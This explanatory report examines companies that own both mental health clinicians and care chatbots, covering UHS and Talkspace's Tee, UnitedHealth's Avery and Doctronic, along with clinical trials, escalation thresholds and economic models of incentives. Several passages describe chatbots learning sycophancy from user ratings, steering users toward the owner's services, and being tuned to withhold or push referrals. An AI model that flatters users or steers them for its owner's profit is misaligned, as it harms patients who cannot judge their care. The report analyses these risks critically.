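# Ownership of care providers and care AI, and how it shapes what the AI does

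## What does it mean to own both the clinicians and the AI that could replace them?

Clinicians and the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do part of their work once belonged to separate businesses, but some health care companies now own both. A company or fund that controls both is a joint owner. The overlap is easiest to see in mental health care, where much of the treatment is talk and millions of people already talk to chatbots. A joint owner decides how its AI behaves. It also has a financial interest in that behavior, because it gains or loses money each time a patient sees one of its clinicians.

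Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has felt depressed for two months and has stopped answering his friends. The company that runs the chatbot also employs therapists and owns psychiatric hospitals. The chatbot can keep talking with him, hand him over to a human clinician (which developers call escalation), or recommend a service such as a weekly therapist or a hospital program. Someone at the company has decided in advance whether the chatbot recommends the company's own services first. Sending him to the company's own therapist may be good advice. It becomes steering when another service would suit him as well or better and the chatbot directs him to the one that pays its owner.

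He would have trouble noticing. Mental health care is what economists call a credence good, a service the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, either for quality or for whether it was needed. If he spends ten days in a hospital and feels better, he still does not know whether four sessions with a therapist would have helped as much.

There is little direct evidence about owners of both care providers and care AI. Researchers have observed how human care changes when investors or insurers buy the providers, and how AI products behave when their makers have something to sell. Claims about how care AI behaves under joint ownership are mostly inferred from that work, and some are only predictions from economic theory.

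### Owners and the ways they get paid

Private equity (PE) firms are one kind of owner. They buy companies, usually with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within about three to seven years. In health care, a PE firm often buys many small practices in the same field and combines them into one large company, called a roll-up. Many US states forbid investors from owning a medical practice outright, so investors there commonly own a management services organization (MSO), which runs the business side of the practice, including billing, leases and software. An MSO may therefore strongly influence which AI the practice uses, even though doctors formally own the practice.

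Insurers usually come to own both the clinicians and the AI through vertical integration, where one company owns successive stages of a service, such as the insurer, the doctor's practice and the pharmacy.

How the provider is paid also matters. Under fee-for-service, it is paid for each visit, test or day of care. Under capitation, it receives a fixed payment per patient per period, whatever care it gives. If the chatbot hands the depressed man to a staff therapist, the provider earns a fee under fee-for-service but takes on a cost under capitation.

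### Where a company can tune the AI

Tuning covers every choice by which a company shapes the behavior of an AI it has deployed. A company need not have built the model to do it. Executives of smaller therapy apps told the reporters of KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* that their products run on models from OpenAI and other developers, and such apps still control a good deal of what the user meets. The main points of control are these:

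- Training data, the examples from which the model learns. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained a chatbot called Therabot on simulated sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) that experts had developed, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).
- The reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to raise. It can come from clinicians' judgments, from users' ratings, or from engagement, meaning how much and how long people use the product.
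- Instructions, the standing text that the model receives along with each conversation. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, instructed a model to match the style and clinical content of human therapists' messages.
- The escalation threshold, the estimated probability of need above which the AI hands a person over. If a company raises it from 5 to 20 percent, someone with an estimated 10 percent chance of needing a clinician stays with the chatbot.
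- The choice between tested versions. The company gives different users different versions, compares them on some measure (symptoms, return visits, booked appointments) and keeps the winner.

A model trained on users' ratings can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that chatbots are good at affirming what people feel, while psychotherapy mostly makes people face what they have been avoiding.

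If a company tests versions of its AI against each other and keeps whichever fills more hospital beds, it can end up with an AI that favors filling beds, even if nobody intended that or wrote an instruction to do it. This is a prediction from how such testing works, and no one has documented a care company doing it.

### How far AI can stand in for a clinician

This matters mainly if AI can do clinicians' work. AI is a substitute for clinicians when its use lowers demand for them, and a complement when its use raises demand. A chatbot that treats depression about as well as a therapist could be a substitute, and several trials offer evidence on whether chatbots can do this.

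The Therabot team published its randomized trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The researchers enrolled 210 adults who reported clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. They gave 106 the chatbot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and put 104 on a waiting list. On a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, scores fell by 6.13 points in the chatbot group and 2.63 on the waiting list, Psychiatric News reported. Participants spent about six hours with Therabot on average, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

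Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports a 51 percent average reduction in depressive symptoms. That figure is the whole improvement among users, and people on the waiting list improved by more than two fifths as much. The 3.5-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure of the chatbot's effect, and it is still substantial. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so it cannot show that Therabot works as well as one. Clinicians also stayed close at hand during the trial. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times.

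Two later trials included human care. In one, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point scale, anxiety fell 2.17 points more with the AI than with group therapy, and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. This implies that the group therapy did almost nothing for anxiety and was a weak comparison. This AI also had human support. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, the system alerted a team on call around the clock when it detected acute distress.

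The Swedish trial by Hlynsson and colleagues compared AI with individual therapists on a narrower task, writing weekly feedback for people taking an online course. The trial assigned 263 adults with social anxiety disorder to take the nine-week course or wait for it. Most of those on the course received feedback from a therapist or an AI, and the researchers misled some of them about which. After treatment, scores were 1.15 points worse with AI feedback on a 68-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the trial stopped early and was too small to rule out a difference that the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. People who took the course without feedback did about as well as those who received it, so it is unclear whether even therapists' feedback helped much. A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it was sent and changed none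 of them. An owner could see this as a reason to drop the psychologist, but the trial excluded people at significant risk of suicide.

It is also unclear whether tuning a chatbot for therapy adds much over a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomized 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone, and found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety. The sample was small, and trials in this field lag behind the technology. OpenAI has since superseded the models the Swedish team used.

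People are already using AI for mental health advice without waiting for the trials. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16 percent of them, and 28 percent of those aged 18 to 29, had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Seven percent of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care, which is very close to what an escalation threshold determines for a user.

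A good part of the current use of AI for mental health probably displaces no clinician, because none was available. Of those who had used AI for this purpose, 42 percent told KFF that they later followed up with a professional, and many of the other 58 percent may not have seen a therapist anyway. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI for mental health (30 against 14 percent). Among people under 30 who used AI for health, 38 percent gave the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment as a major reason. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot work, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for each available provider. Price also favors AI. In *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, Park, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,155 students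 and 651 other adults, who saw therapists as more supportive and better at tailoring help, and AI as cheaper and easier to reach.

Prescribing is different because the law has reserved it for licensed professionals. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot that Utah launched in January 2026, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for depression. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, as of July, human doctors still reviewed every renewal and the company expected to automate the process fully soon. A second Utah agreement, with Legion Health, covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* says that AI may not diagnose, start a treatment, change a dose or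 switch a drug. It must pass riskier cases to a human, so the state has written part of the escalation rule.

In early figures from the Doctronic pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent, TechTarget reported. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations, so in six or seven of every hundred cases the AI favored a renewal that the doctor did not endorse. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, which means the company that hopes to sell the AI was paying the people who evaluated it. A state office has begun an independent review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program and complained that "financial motivations" had overridden patient safety.

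### When AI brings clinicians more work

The closest evidence on a company owning both clinicians and AI comes from China. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (Zhang, Zheng and Yan, 2026) studies a platform with over 43 million registered patients and about 42,000 licensed counselors. Counselors answer patients' posts for free in public forums and sell private consultations, which supply most of the platform's revenue. In February 2023, the platform added an AI that replied to posts in one of its two main forums but not the other. The AI soon wrote nearly a hundred times as many replies per week as the average counselor.

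After the AI launched, counselors' replies in the AI forum rose slightly, while patients' posts there roughly doubled compared with the same weeks of the previous year. Counselors' responses depended on their motives. Those who had answered for free and never sold a consultation wrote less, while those who had sold consultations without posting in public began to post more, presumably to stay visible to clients. Counselors who were active in public after the launch gained new paying clients, and idle ones lost them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI and counselors acted as complements.

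Their own estimates support a weaker version of that. Patients' posts in the forum without AI fell by about 64 percent. The model implies that without AI the two forums would have had roughly 390 and 690 posts a week. Applying both changes to those volumes moves the total only from about 1,070 posts to 1,050, so much of the new activity had moved from one forum to the other. The paid side looks similar. Idle counselors account for seven in eight of the weekly records, and when the estimates for idle and active counselors are weighted accordingly, the average counselor lost a little new business. The researchers also sorted counselors by what they did after the launch, so the active group may include many who were already seeking clients in other ways. The study does establish that AI can work alongside human counselors, answer most of the posts, and leave those who compete for attention with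 more paying clients than before.

A joint owner's purpose for a chatbot depends on whether AI substitutes for clinicians or complements them. If it substitutes for them, the chatbot competes with the owner's clinics for patients, and whether the owner minds depends on how it is paid. If AI is a complement, the owner has reason to offer the chatbot as widely as possible, because it finds patients for the clinics. The Chinese platform earned its money from consultations and placed its AI in a free forum, alongside the people who sold those consultations.

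The owner decides where to place a chatbot and how to configure it. A chatbot with a low escalation threshold and a booking link sends people to therapists. If the same model has a high threshold and is rewarded for long conversations, more people will keep talking to it instead. Whether AI replaces clinicians or sends them patients therefore depends partly on the technology and partly on what its owner wants from it.

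## Who owns both today, and what do they gain from it?

The clearest case in mental health care of one company owning both care providers and AI is Universal Health Services (UHS), a Pennsylvania hospital company that completed its purchase of the online therapy company Talkspace on August 17, 2026. Talkspace already had its own chatbot. UnitedHealth, an insurer that already owned clinics, built a chatbot for its members, and several AI companies have bought medical practices. Private equity firms have also formed ventures with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, but those ties are much looser.

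Most public information about these arrangements comes from the companies' own announcements and interviews, which are better evidence of what the companies plan than of how their AI behaves.

### A hospital company with a therapy chatbot

Universal Health Services (UHS) paid $835 million for Talkspace, its biggest deal in 15 years. UHS was already the largest US provider of behavioral health care (care for mental illness and addiction), with 182 hospitals and 110 outpatient facilities, according to The Inquirer's *Universal Health Services wants to create something new with Talkspace acquisition* (2026). Talkspace added about 6,000 licensed clinicians. More than 200 million people can see them through an insurer, employer, school or government program, according to Universal Health Services (2026). Talkspace is much smaller than UHS. It took in $123.4 million in the first half of 2026 and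 lost $7.8 million, while UHS had revenue of about $17.4 billion in 2025.

Talkspace already provided care and owned a care AI before UHS bought it. On June 9, 2026, it launched Tee, a chatbot for adults (Talkspace, 2026). The company calls Tee a "fine-tuned" large language model, which usually means an existing model that a developer has trained further. Tee remembers earlier conversations and costs $19.99 a month after a free week. Talkspace markets Tee as a safer alternative to general chatbots and says it does not replace a therapist. A provider can also own a care AI without buying another company. Spring Health (2026), another mental health company, launched an AI called Guide in April.

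The price of Tee may change. Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the company was still working out how to charge for it. He hopes employers will offer Tee to their staff as a cheaper form of support. Talkspace has also begun talking to insurers, but he expects them to wait for results.

Tee can hand a user over to a human in two ways. First, software scans conversations for ten kinds of risk, including suicide, violence and abuse, and when it flags one, a clinician decides whether to step in. The clinician might book a therapy appointment, arrange emergency care or, in extreme situations, send the police to check on the user. Second, users who would simply do better with a human therapist are "directed to sign up for Talkspace therapy," according to Talkspace's *A private place to talk about anything, at any time*.

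Talkspace has described its handling of dangerous cases inconsistently. Its launch announcement promised "real-time oversight by licensed clinicians," but its website warns that "there is no real-time human monitoring of your conversations." Both statements could be true if software watches every conversation and clinicians see only the ones it flags. Which conversations reach a clinician would then depend on the escalation threshold, which Talkspace gives in neither place. Cohen said in 2025 that retraining had raised the accuracy of the company's suicide-risk detector from 83 to 92 percent (Behavioral Health Business, *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs*, 2025). That figure is hard to interpret because few users are suicidal at any given moment, so a detector that never flagged anyone could score above 92 percent on ordinary conversations.

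Talkspace says it can often match a person with a therapist the same day and that the average insured patient pays $10 a session, so for many users this is a good recommendation. Finding out whether Tee also steers people away from local clinics would require data on its recommendations.

Since August, the owner's services have included hospitals, and UHS plans to refer patients between its services and Talkspace. Marc Miller, the chief executive of UHS, told The Inquirer that Talkspace patients who need more care will "immediately be referred to all of the different options that UHS offers." UHS also plans to suggest Talkspace to patients leaving its hospitals and intensive outpatient programs. Miller was talking about Talkspace's patients in general and did not say that Tee itself would recommend UHS hospitals. He also said it was too early to project how many patients would move either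 way, according to Healthcare Dive's *‘A game changer’* (2026).

### An insurer with doctors and a chatbot

UnitedHealth Group owns the largest US health insurer, UnitedHealthcare. It also owns Optum, which runs clinics and manages drug benefits. Marketplace's *UnitedHealth stopped insuring some people. Its profits rose* (2026) attributed the company's higher profits in the third quarter of 2026 to changes in whom it insures, new technology and its ownership of businesses outside insurance.

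At its peak, the clinic business, Optum Health, employed or contracted with around 90,000 physicians. Becker's Payer Issues' *What comes next for Optum’s care delivery business, per its CEO* (2026) reports that the company has since cut its affiliated network by nearly 20 percent after expanding too fast. Many of these doctors are contractors rather than employees, but UnitedHealth owns some large practices outright. In 2022 it paid about $2 billion for Kelsey-Seybold Clinic in Houston, which has more than 500 physicians.

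Optum Health's business centers on value-based care, in which providers gain by keeping the total cost of a patient's care down, often under capitation. Its chief executive, Krista Nelson, cites internal research in which Optum's patients under such contracts had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions. That might reflect better care, stricter care or healthier patients, and the company's figure alone is not enough to tell which. Whatever the reason, UnitedHealth often gains when a patient stays out of the hospital, whereas UHS is trying to provide more days of care.

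In March 2026 the company launched Avery, a chatbot for its insurance members. It was first available to about 6.5 million people with employer plans and 160,000 in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal program for older people. The company planned to reach 20.5 million members by the end of the year, according to UnitedHealth Group's *UnitedHealthcare Introduces AI Companion Empowering People with Simpler Navigation, Personal Experience* (2026). Avery answers questions about coverage and claims, estimates costs, searches for doctors, and can phone a primary care office to book an appointment.

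Avery mostly does call-center work. It substitutes for UnitedHealthcare's "advocates," the employees who answer members' questions, much more than for doctors, so UnitedHealth fits the definition of a joint owner only loosely. Sandeep Dadlani, who runs Optum's data and technology division, said that almost 99 percent of the company's AI applications are administrative and added, "We are not getting into diagnostic AI" (Miami Herald, *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*, 2026).

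Helping a member choose a doctor is administrative work, but it can determine what care the member gets and who earns the money. UnitedHealth says that Avery guides members to "quality, affordable network providers." On *Meet Avery*, a page for employers and insurance brokers, UnitedHealthcare promises to connect members to "appropriate, cost-effective care options." A member may well want a cheaper doctor, but some of those options may be Optum clinics, which neither description mentions. Because UnitedHealth owns both Avery and the clinics, it could use Avery to favor them, but these descriptions do not show that it has done so.

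UnitedHealth's main evidence that Avery works is that its users need no help from an advocate 90 percent of the time. In Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare launches Avery, a generative AI companion for members*, a spokesperson and an executive said the company trained Avery on patterns from advocates' conversations and voice calls, and judges it on accuracy, completeness, resolution, time and requests for further support. The executive described the 90 percent figure as users who had not *requested* additional assistance, so a member who gave up in frustration would count as a success.

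Avery is part of a much larger program. UnitedHealth plans to invest $3 billion in AI over 2026 and 2027, and expects to cut operating costs by almost $1 billion in 2026, largely through AI. Some of UnitedHealth's older software has affected care more directly. Plaintiffs in class actions claim that the company relied on an algorithm from its subsidiary naviHealth to limit care, including admissions to rehabilitation and nursing facilities after a hospital stay. According to the Miami Herald, a federal inspector general found that companies using the algorithm denied such care more often, and that patients who appealed almost always won.

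UnitedHealth disputes the plaintiffs' claims and says the algorithm does not dictate how long patients can stay in care facilities. The inspector general's comparison also does not show whether stricter insurers were more likely to choose the algorithm. But the finding is one of the few observations in this field of the decisions insurers made when they used such a tool.

### AI companies that buy clinicians

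Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah's pilot, started as an AI company. It has supported more than 30 million health encounters in two years through its chatbot and a network of licensed clinicians, who offer video visits for $39 in all 50 states. In July 2026 it bought Summer Health, a service that lets parents text pediatricians. *Doctronic Acquires Virtual Pediatric Platform Summer Health to Expand AI Primary Care* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Doctronic will train its AI on more than 100,000 of Summer Health's past exchanges with families. Parents will describe a child's symptoms to the AI first, and it will pass them to a physician if it determines they need one.

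A small change in the escalation threshold could be worth millions of dollars. As an illustration, if one in every hundred of those 30 million encounters led to a $39 visit, the resulting 300,000 visits would bring in $11.7 million.

*The AI virtual-care consolidation wave* (Bruce, 2026) notes that Included Health, another virtual care company, announced an acquisition in the same week as Doctronic. Oura, which makes a ring that tracks sleep and heart rate, bought the online medical advice provider Counsel Health for $625 million, according to HIT Consultant, the trade site that carried Pennic's report. Oura could have its ring prompt wearers to consult its own doctors, though this is a guess. The same site reported that Sword, which offers AI-assisted physical therapy, bought the mental health app Headspace for up to $300 million.

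### Private equity and the AI developers

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a venture with private equity firms and other investors to help midsized companies use their AI. The private equity firms own many such companies and bring them in as customers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* lists health care among the sectors both developers are pushing into. Axios reported no patient-facing use and said demand was strongest for coding tools.

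The two ventures differ in who owns them. Anthropic's venture has $1.5 billion, and Anthropic holds a minority stake on a par with those of lead investors such as Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, according to Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants*. OpenAI's venture raised $4 billion from around 20 firms, including TPG and Bain Capital, and OpenAI is investing about $500 million. Axios does not give OpenAI's share, but the deal valued the venture at $10 billion before the new money came in, so $4 billion would ordinarily buy less than 30 percent of it. The rest would belong to the earlier owners, presumably OpenAI, which would make the private equity firms minority holders.

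Neither arrangement amounts to joint ownership. A private equity firm that owns a chain of clinics and a stake in one of these ventures controls the clinics but not the model. It could still tune the AI its clinics use by setting the instructions and the escalation threshold. Anthropic's venture is also developing deployment "templates" so that what works at one company can be copied at the next. If it ever made a template for clinics, the same choices about when to involve a human could spread to many practices operating under different names. This is speculation, since neither developer has announced such a product in Axios' reports.

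Hospital companies can hold small stakes in AI developers too. Universal Health Services (UHS) has invested more than $20 million in Hippocratic AI, which develops health care agents, according to *Universal Health Services at Barclays Conference*, AllMind AI's automated summary of an investor event. UHS gains if the developer succeeds, but its stake probably doesn't give it much say over the model.

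### Referrals, staff and customers

Executives talk about referrals more than any other gain. Cohen expects UHS to send Talkspace many more patients, and Miller said that the vast majority of Talkspace's patients are people UHS "never would have touched." The revenue from each session helps explain their enthusiasm. Dividing Talkspace's revenue for the first half of 2026 by its 933,000 insured sessions gives about $132 a session. This is slightly too high because some of the revenue came from elsewhere, and Talkspace also has to pay the therapist out of it. Even so, a single therapy session brings in more revenue than six months of a Tee subscription.

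UHS also needs more patient volume. Its behavioral health division had aimed to increase adjusted patient days, a measure of hospital activity that includes outpatient work, by 2 to 3 percent a year. It missed that goal in 2025 and lowered the target for 2026 to between 1 and 2 percent. Miller told Healthcare Dive that Talkspace should help UHS reach its target. In another Healthcare Dive interview, *‘Ultimately it’s going to be a great financial decision’* (2026), Miller presented the deal as a way to treat people in the setting that suits them. Miller also said that UHS was now focusing on outpatient care, so more referrals need not mean more people in hospital beds.

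A company can arrange referrals without owning the providers. In July 2026, Headspace set up partnerships with four specialist providers for members with more serious needs (Pennic, 2026, *Headspace Expands Specialty Care Ecosystem via Partnerships*). A company that owns the provider also receives the revenue from the care that follows, and it doesn't have to negotiate each handover with an outside partner.

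AI can also bring existing patients back to their clinicians. Talkspace uses AI to make each patient a short personal podcast after a session, and Cohen says that patients who listen are 30 percent more likely to book their next session. Patients who listen are probably already more committed to therapy, so the podcast may cause little of that difference. Still, the figure shows that Talkspace tracks how its AI relates to bookings.

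Licensed staff are also useful to an AI company because they can oversee its AI. When Tee flags a conversation, a licensed clinician has to review it, and Talkspace has thousands under contract. Staff had to step in repeatedly even in the small Therabot trial, so a chatbot with many users could need many people on call. Doctronic had its own physicians check the AI's prescription renewals in Utah. An AI company without clinicians has to hire them or pay another company for their time. Extra staff appeal to UHS because unfilled jobs had limited how many patients it could see.

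Joint owners also get customers without advertising. UnitedHealthcare could offer Avery to millions of people on its first day because they already used the insurer's app. The Chamber of Commerce article describes UHS as a "built-in distribution channel" for Tee, which Talkspace would otherwise have to market to strangers.

### Records of human care as training data

Cohen told the Chamber of Commerce that Talkspace built Tee on some 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. Talkspace held about 460,000 insured sessions in the last quarter of 2025, and at that rate 450 million would take more than two centuries, so the pieces cannot be whole sessions. They are presumably much smaller, such as single messages or entries in a patient's record.

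Data like this is hard to get any other way. Public text contains plenty of advice about depression but very little of what therapists write and do from session to session with depressed patients. In theory, a model trained on a provider's records could also learn that provider's habits, such as referring patients to the company's own hospitals, though nobody has reported this about Tee.

Talkspace says that it anonymized the data and that users had consented to share it. Users agree to a privacy policy that lets Talkspace use their chat, audio and video communication to "develop new products," according to Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. A person who agreed to that policy in order to see a therapist has consented in a sense, but may have had no idea that the sessions could help build a chatbot. Residents of the European Union can opt out of some uses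 of their data, but Americans do not get a similar option. They can ask Talkspace to delete their data, though this does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

Larger customers can get better terms because they have bargaining power that people who sign up on their own lack. New York City has a contract with Talkspace, and a spokesperson for the city's health department told Proof News that the company may use data only to provide the services.

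Talkspace describes Tee's privacy protections as "HIPAA-grade," after the main US health privacy law, but the Chamber of Commerce notes that some legal observers question whether tools like Tee fully meet that law's requirements for removing identifying information. This is difficult to do with therapy records because a patient's story can identify them even after software has deleted the names.

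Critics suspect that the practice goes well beyond Talkspace. In Stoller and Dayen (2026), *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a podcast episode about the companies that connect therapists with patients and insurers, the host who introduces the episode says without qualification that these companies record sessions and use the transcripts to train AI therapists. The written summary says only that companies are "sometimes" recording and that there are "concerns" about training. WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes an anonymous website that offered to buy audio of therapy sessions. A psychologist named Jackson, who chairs the American Psychological Association's committee on mental health technology, assumed that the buyer was training a chatbot but could not find out who it was. If that guess was right, developers without clinics are willing to pay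 for what joint owners already have. The evidence is firmer for Talkspace, which has confirmed its use of clinical records, and for Doctronic, whose plans are public.

### How concentrated AI care is

People who turn to AI for mental health support mostly use general-purpose chatbots, according to EMARKETER's *Mental health brands add AI companions to compete with general-purpose chatbots*, which gives no market shares. Despite these deals, the evidence does not support the idea that a few joint owners already dominate AI care. OpenAI has reported that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, of whom one in four asks about health care in a given week. That is over 200 million people, although many of their questions are ones that nobody would take to a clinician. Talkspace had about 5,000 patients paying out of pocket in the first half of 2026, and Tee costs the public $20 a month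 and competes with free chatbots.

Market shares would be hard to calculate even with full data from every company, because they would depend on whether to count users, hours or revenue, and on whether a conversation with ChatGPT about a panic attack counts as care. The market for human therapists looks far from concentrated. UHS may be the biggest company in its field, but the psychologist Linda Michaels told Stoller and Dayen that many American therapists run one-person practices.

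Control could be more concentrated one level down, among the developers whose models run inside many care apps. Particular patients can also face high concentration even when it is low nationally. For example, staff at a UHS hospital will tell departing patients about Talkspace, and a UnitedHealthcare member who opens the insurer's app to look for a doctor will find Avery there.

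## How does owning both change what the owner wants the AI to do?

When a chatbot hands a user over to a clinician, a company that owns only the chatbot may lose a customer. A company that also owns the care provider may gain a patient or take on a cost, depending on how it earns money. Most of the ideas needed to analyze this come from decades-old economic research on monopolists, car mechanics and doctors. Those ideas yield predictions about care AI, but researchers have not yet tested them on a chatbot whose owner also provides care.

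### Competing with one's own clinics

A company with clinics may not want a good chatbot. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explained why a monopolist gains less from a cheaper way to make its product than an inventor who has no profits to lose and charges a competitive industry a royalty for the method. The monopolist earns a profit P before the invention and P′ after it, so the invention is worth only P′ − P to it. If the method cuts costs drastically, the inventor can collect the full P′. If the saving is smaller, the inventor collects it on every unit the industry sells, while a monopolist saves on fewer units because it limits output to keep its price high.

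Economists call this the replacement effect, a name that Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, credits to Jean Tirole. Suppose a chain of clinics earns $10 million a year from therapy, and a chatbot could take over all of that business and earn $12 million. The chatbot is worth $2 million a year to the chain and $12 million to a start-up. If developing it costs the equivalent of $3 million a year, only the start-up will build it.

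However, the chain can protect its $10 million only if nobody else builds the chatbot. UHS and UnitedHealth can't count on that, since their patients can already talk to ChatGPT. Suppose the start-up's chatbot would cut the chain's therapy profit to $4 million. Building one first is then worth $8 million to the chain, because it would earn $12 million instead of $4 million. Chen and Schwartz (2010), in *Product Innovation Incentives*, trace this pre-emption argument to Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. The argument may help explain why Talkspace launched Tee, even though Tee could take some business from its own therapists.

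Arrow also had in mind an invention that makes the same product more cheaply, whereas a company can sell a chatbot alongside therapy. Chen and Schwartz show that selling both products can reverse Arrow's result, even for a monopolist that no rival threatens. The new product takes sales from the old one, which reduces the monopolist's gain from introducing it. But a company that owns both can set their prices together, for example by charging more for therapy so that more people choose the chatbot. In their model, where some customers prefer each product, the monopolist gains more than a newcomer would if the new product offers more value or costs less to make.

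Chatbots cost much less to provide than therapy, though many people value them less. Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey found earlier that the newcomer gains more when customers all agree on which product is better. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether a joint owner will hold its AI back or develop it eagerly.

### Which customers the owner tries to please

A company that offers a chatbot has to decide how good to make it. Michael Spence argued in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopolist judges an improvement by its value to the marginal customer, who would stop buying if the deal got slightly worse. The company can raise its price by only as much as that customer would pay for the improvement. Whether the improvement is worth making for society depends on customers' average gain.

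Suppose better detection of suicide risk would cost $2 a month per subscriber. The average subscriber values it at $5, because a few people need it badly, but the marginal subscriber is mildly stressed and values it at $1. Improving the detector would lose the company $1 per subscriber, so the company leaves it as it is. If the marginal subscriber is instead an anxious parent who values detection more than most users do, the company may spend too much on it.

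A better detector finds more people who need a clinician, so a company that owns both the AI and the clinics also has to consider whether its clinics gain or lose money on each of them.

Software also makes it easy to give different customers different quality. Dall'Ara and Sartori point out in *Screening in Digital Monopolies* that a company that has built a good digital product can make and distribute worse versions at no extra cost. They find that a monopolist invests too little in its best version. It may also keep that version from people who pay less, although giving it to them would cost nothing. This applies better to instructions and escalation thresholds than to the underlying model, because larger models cost more to run.

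### Care that patients cannot judge

Spence's customers know what they are buying, but patients often don't. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses a simple model of credence goods to explain what can go wrong. In the model, a customer has either a minor or a serious problem and does not know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive one fixes either.

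The customer ends up cured in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment. Only someone who had the serious problem and got the cheap treatment discovers that something went wrong. Someone who had the minor problem and got the expensive treatment feels fine and never learns that it was unnecessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

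In the model, there are two ways to keep a seller honest. The first is to set equal profit margins on both treatments, which removes the reason to lie. This applies when customers can check which treatment they received but not which one they needed, because the seller would otherwise always provide the one with the higher margin. The second is to charge the same fixed price for either treatment and make the seller liable if the cheap one fails. The seller then provides the cheapest treatment that works.

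Capitation resembles the fixed price, so it relies heavily on liability. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that weak liability may explain complaints about undertreatment by health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which treat members for a fixed fee. An individual doctor's professional ethics can partly make up for weak liability, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer write, "With profit seeking institutions, this solution does not work." This matters for care AI because the company, not the clinician in the room, decides when the chatbot hands someone over.

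In care AI, the chatbot is the cheap treatment and the clinician is the expensive one. The model assumes that patients notice undertreatment, which is somewhat optimistic in mental health, because someone who is still depressed after three months with a chatbot may blame the depression rather than the treatment.

### Diversion and the escalation threshold

Diversion is the share of customers leaving one product who move to a particular other product. A company that owns both a chatbot and a care provider keeps the sale when a user leaves the chatbot for one of its own clinicians. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this changes the escalation threshold.

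A chatbot user needs human care with probability q. A visit to a clinician costs society $150: $120 for the clinic and $30 for the patient's time. The visit is worth $1,000 to someone who needs it and nothing to anyone else. Its expected benefit is therefore $1,000 × q, so the chatbot should refer the user to a clinician when q exceeds 0.15.

The owner expects to pay $400 in liability if the chatbot keeps someone who needed a clinician. If a user has probability q of needing one, keeping that user costs the owner $400 × q on average. The owner therefore wants the chatbot to hand the user over only when q is higher than the owner's loss from a handover divided by $400.

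A joint owner with a free chatbot and fee-for-service clinics receives $180 for a visit and spends $120 on it. Each handover earns it $60 and avoids the liability, so it hands users over at any q. Under capitation, a joint owner receives nothing extra for the visit but still spends the $120, so it hands users over only when q exceeds 0.30. A company that sells only an AI subscription loses $80 in future fees when a user leaves, so it hands users over only when q exceeds 0.20.

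Both joint owners do worse than the AI-only company here. The fee-for-service owner hands over users with a q of 0.05, who get an average benefit of $50 from a visit that costs $150, so each visit wastes $100. The capitated owner keeps users with a q of 0.25, who would get an average benefit of $250 from the same visit, so it forgoes a net benefit of $100 for each user it keeps.

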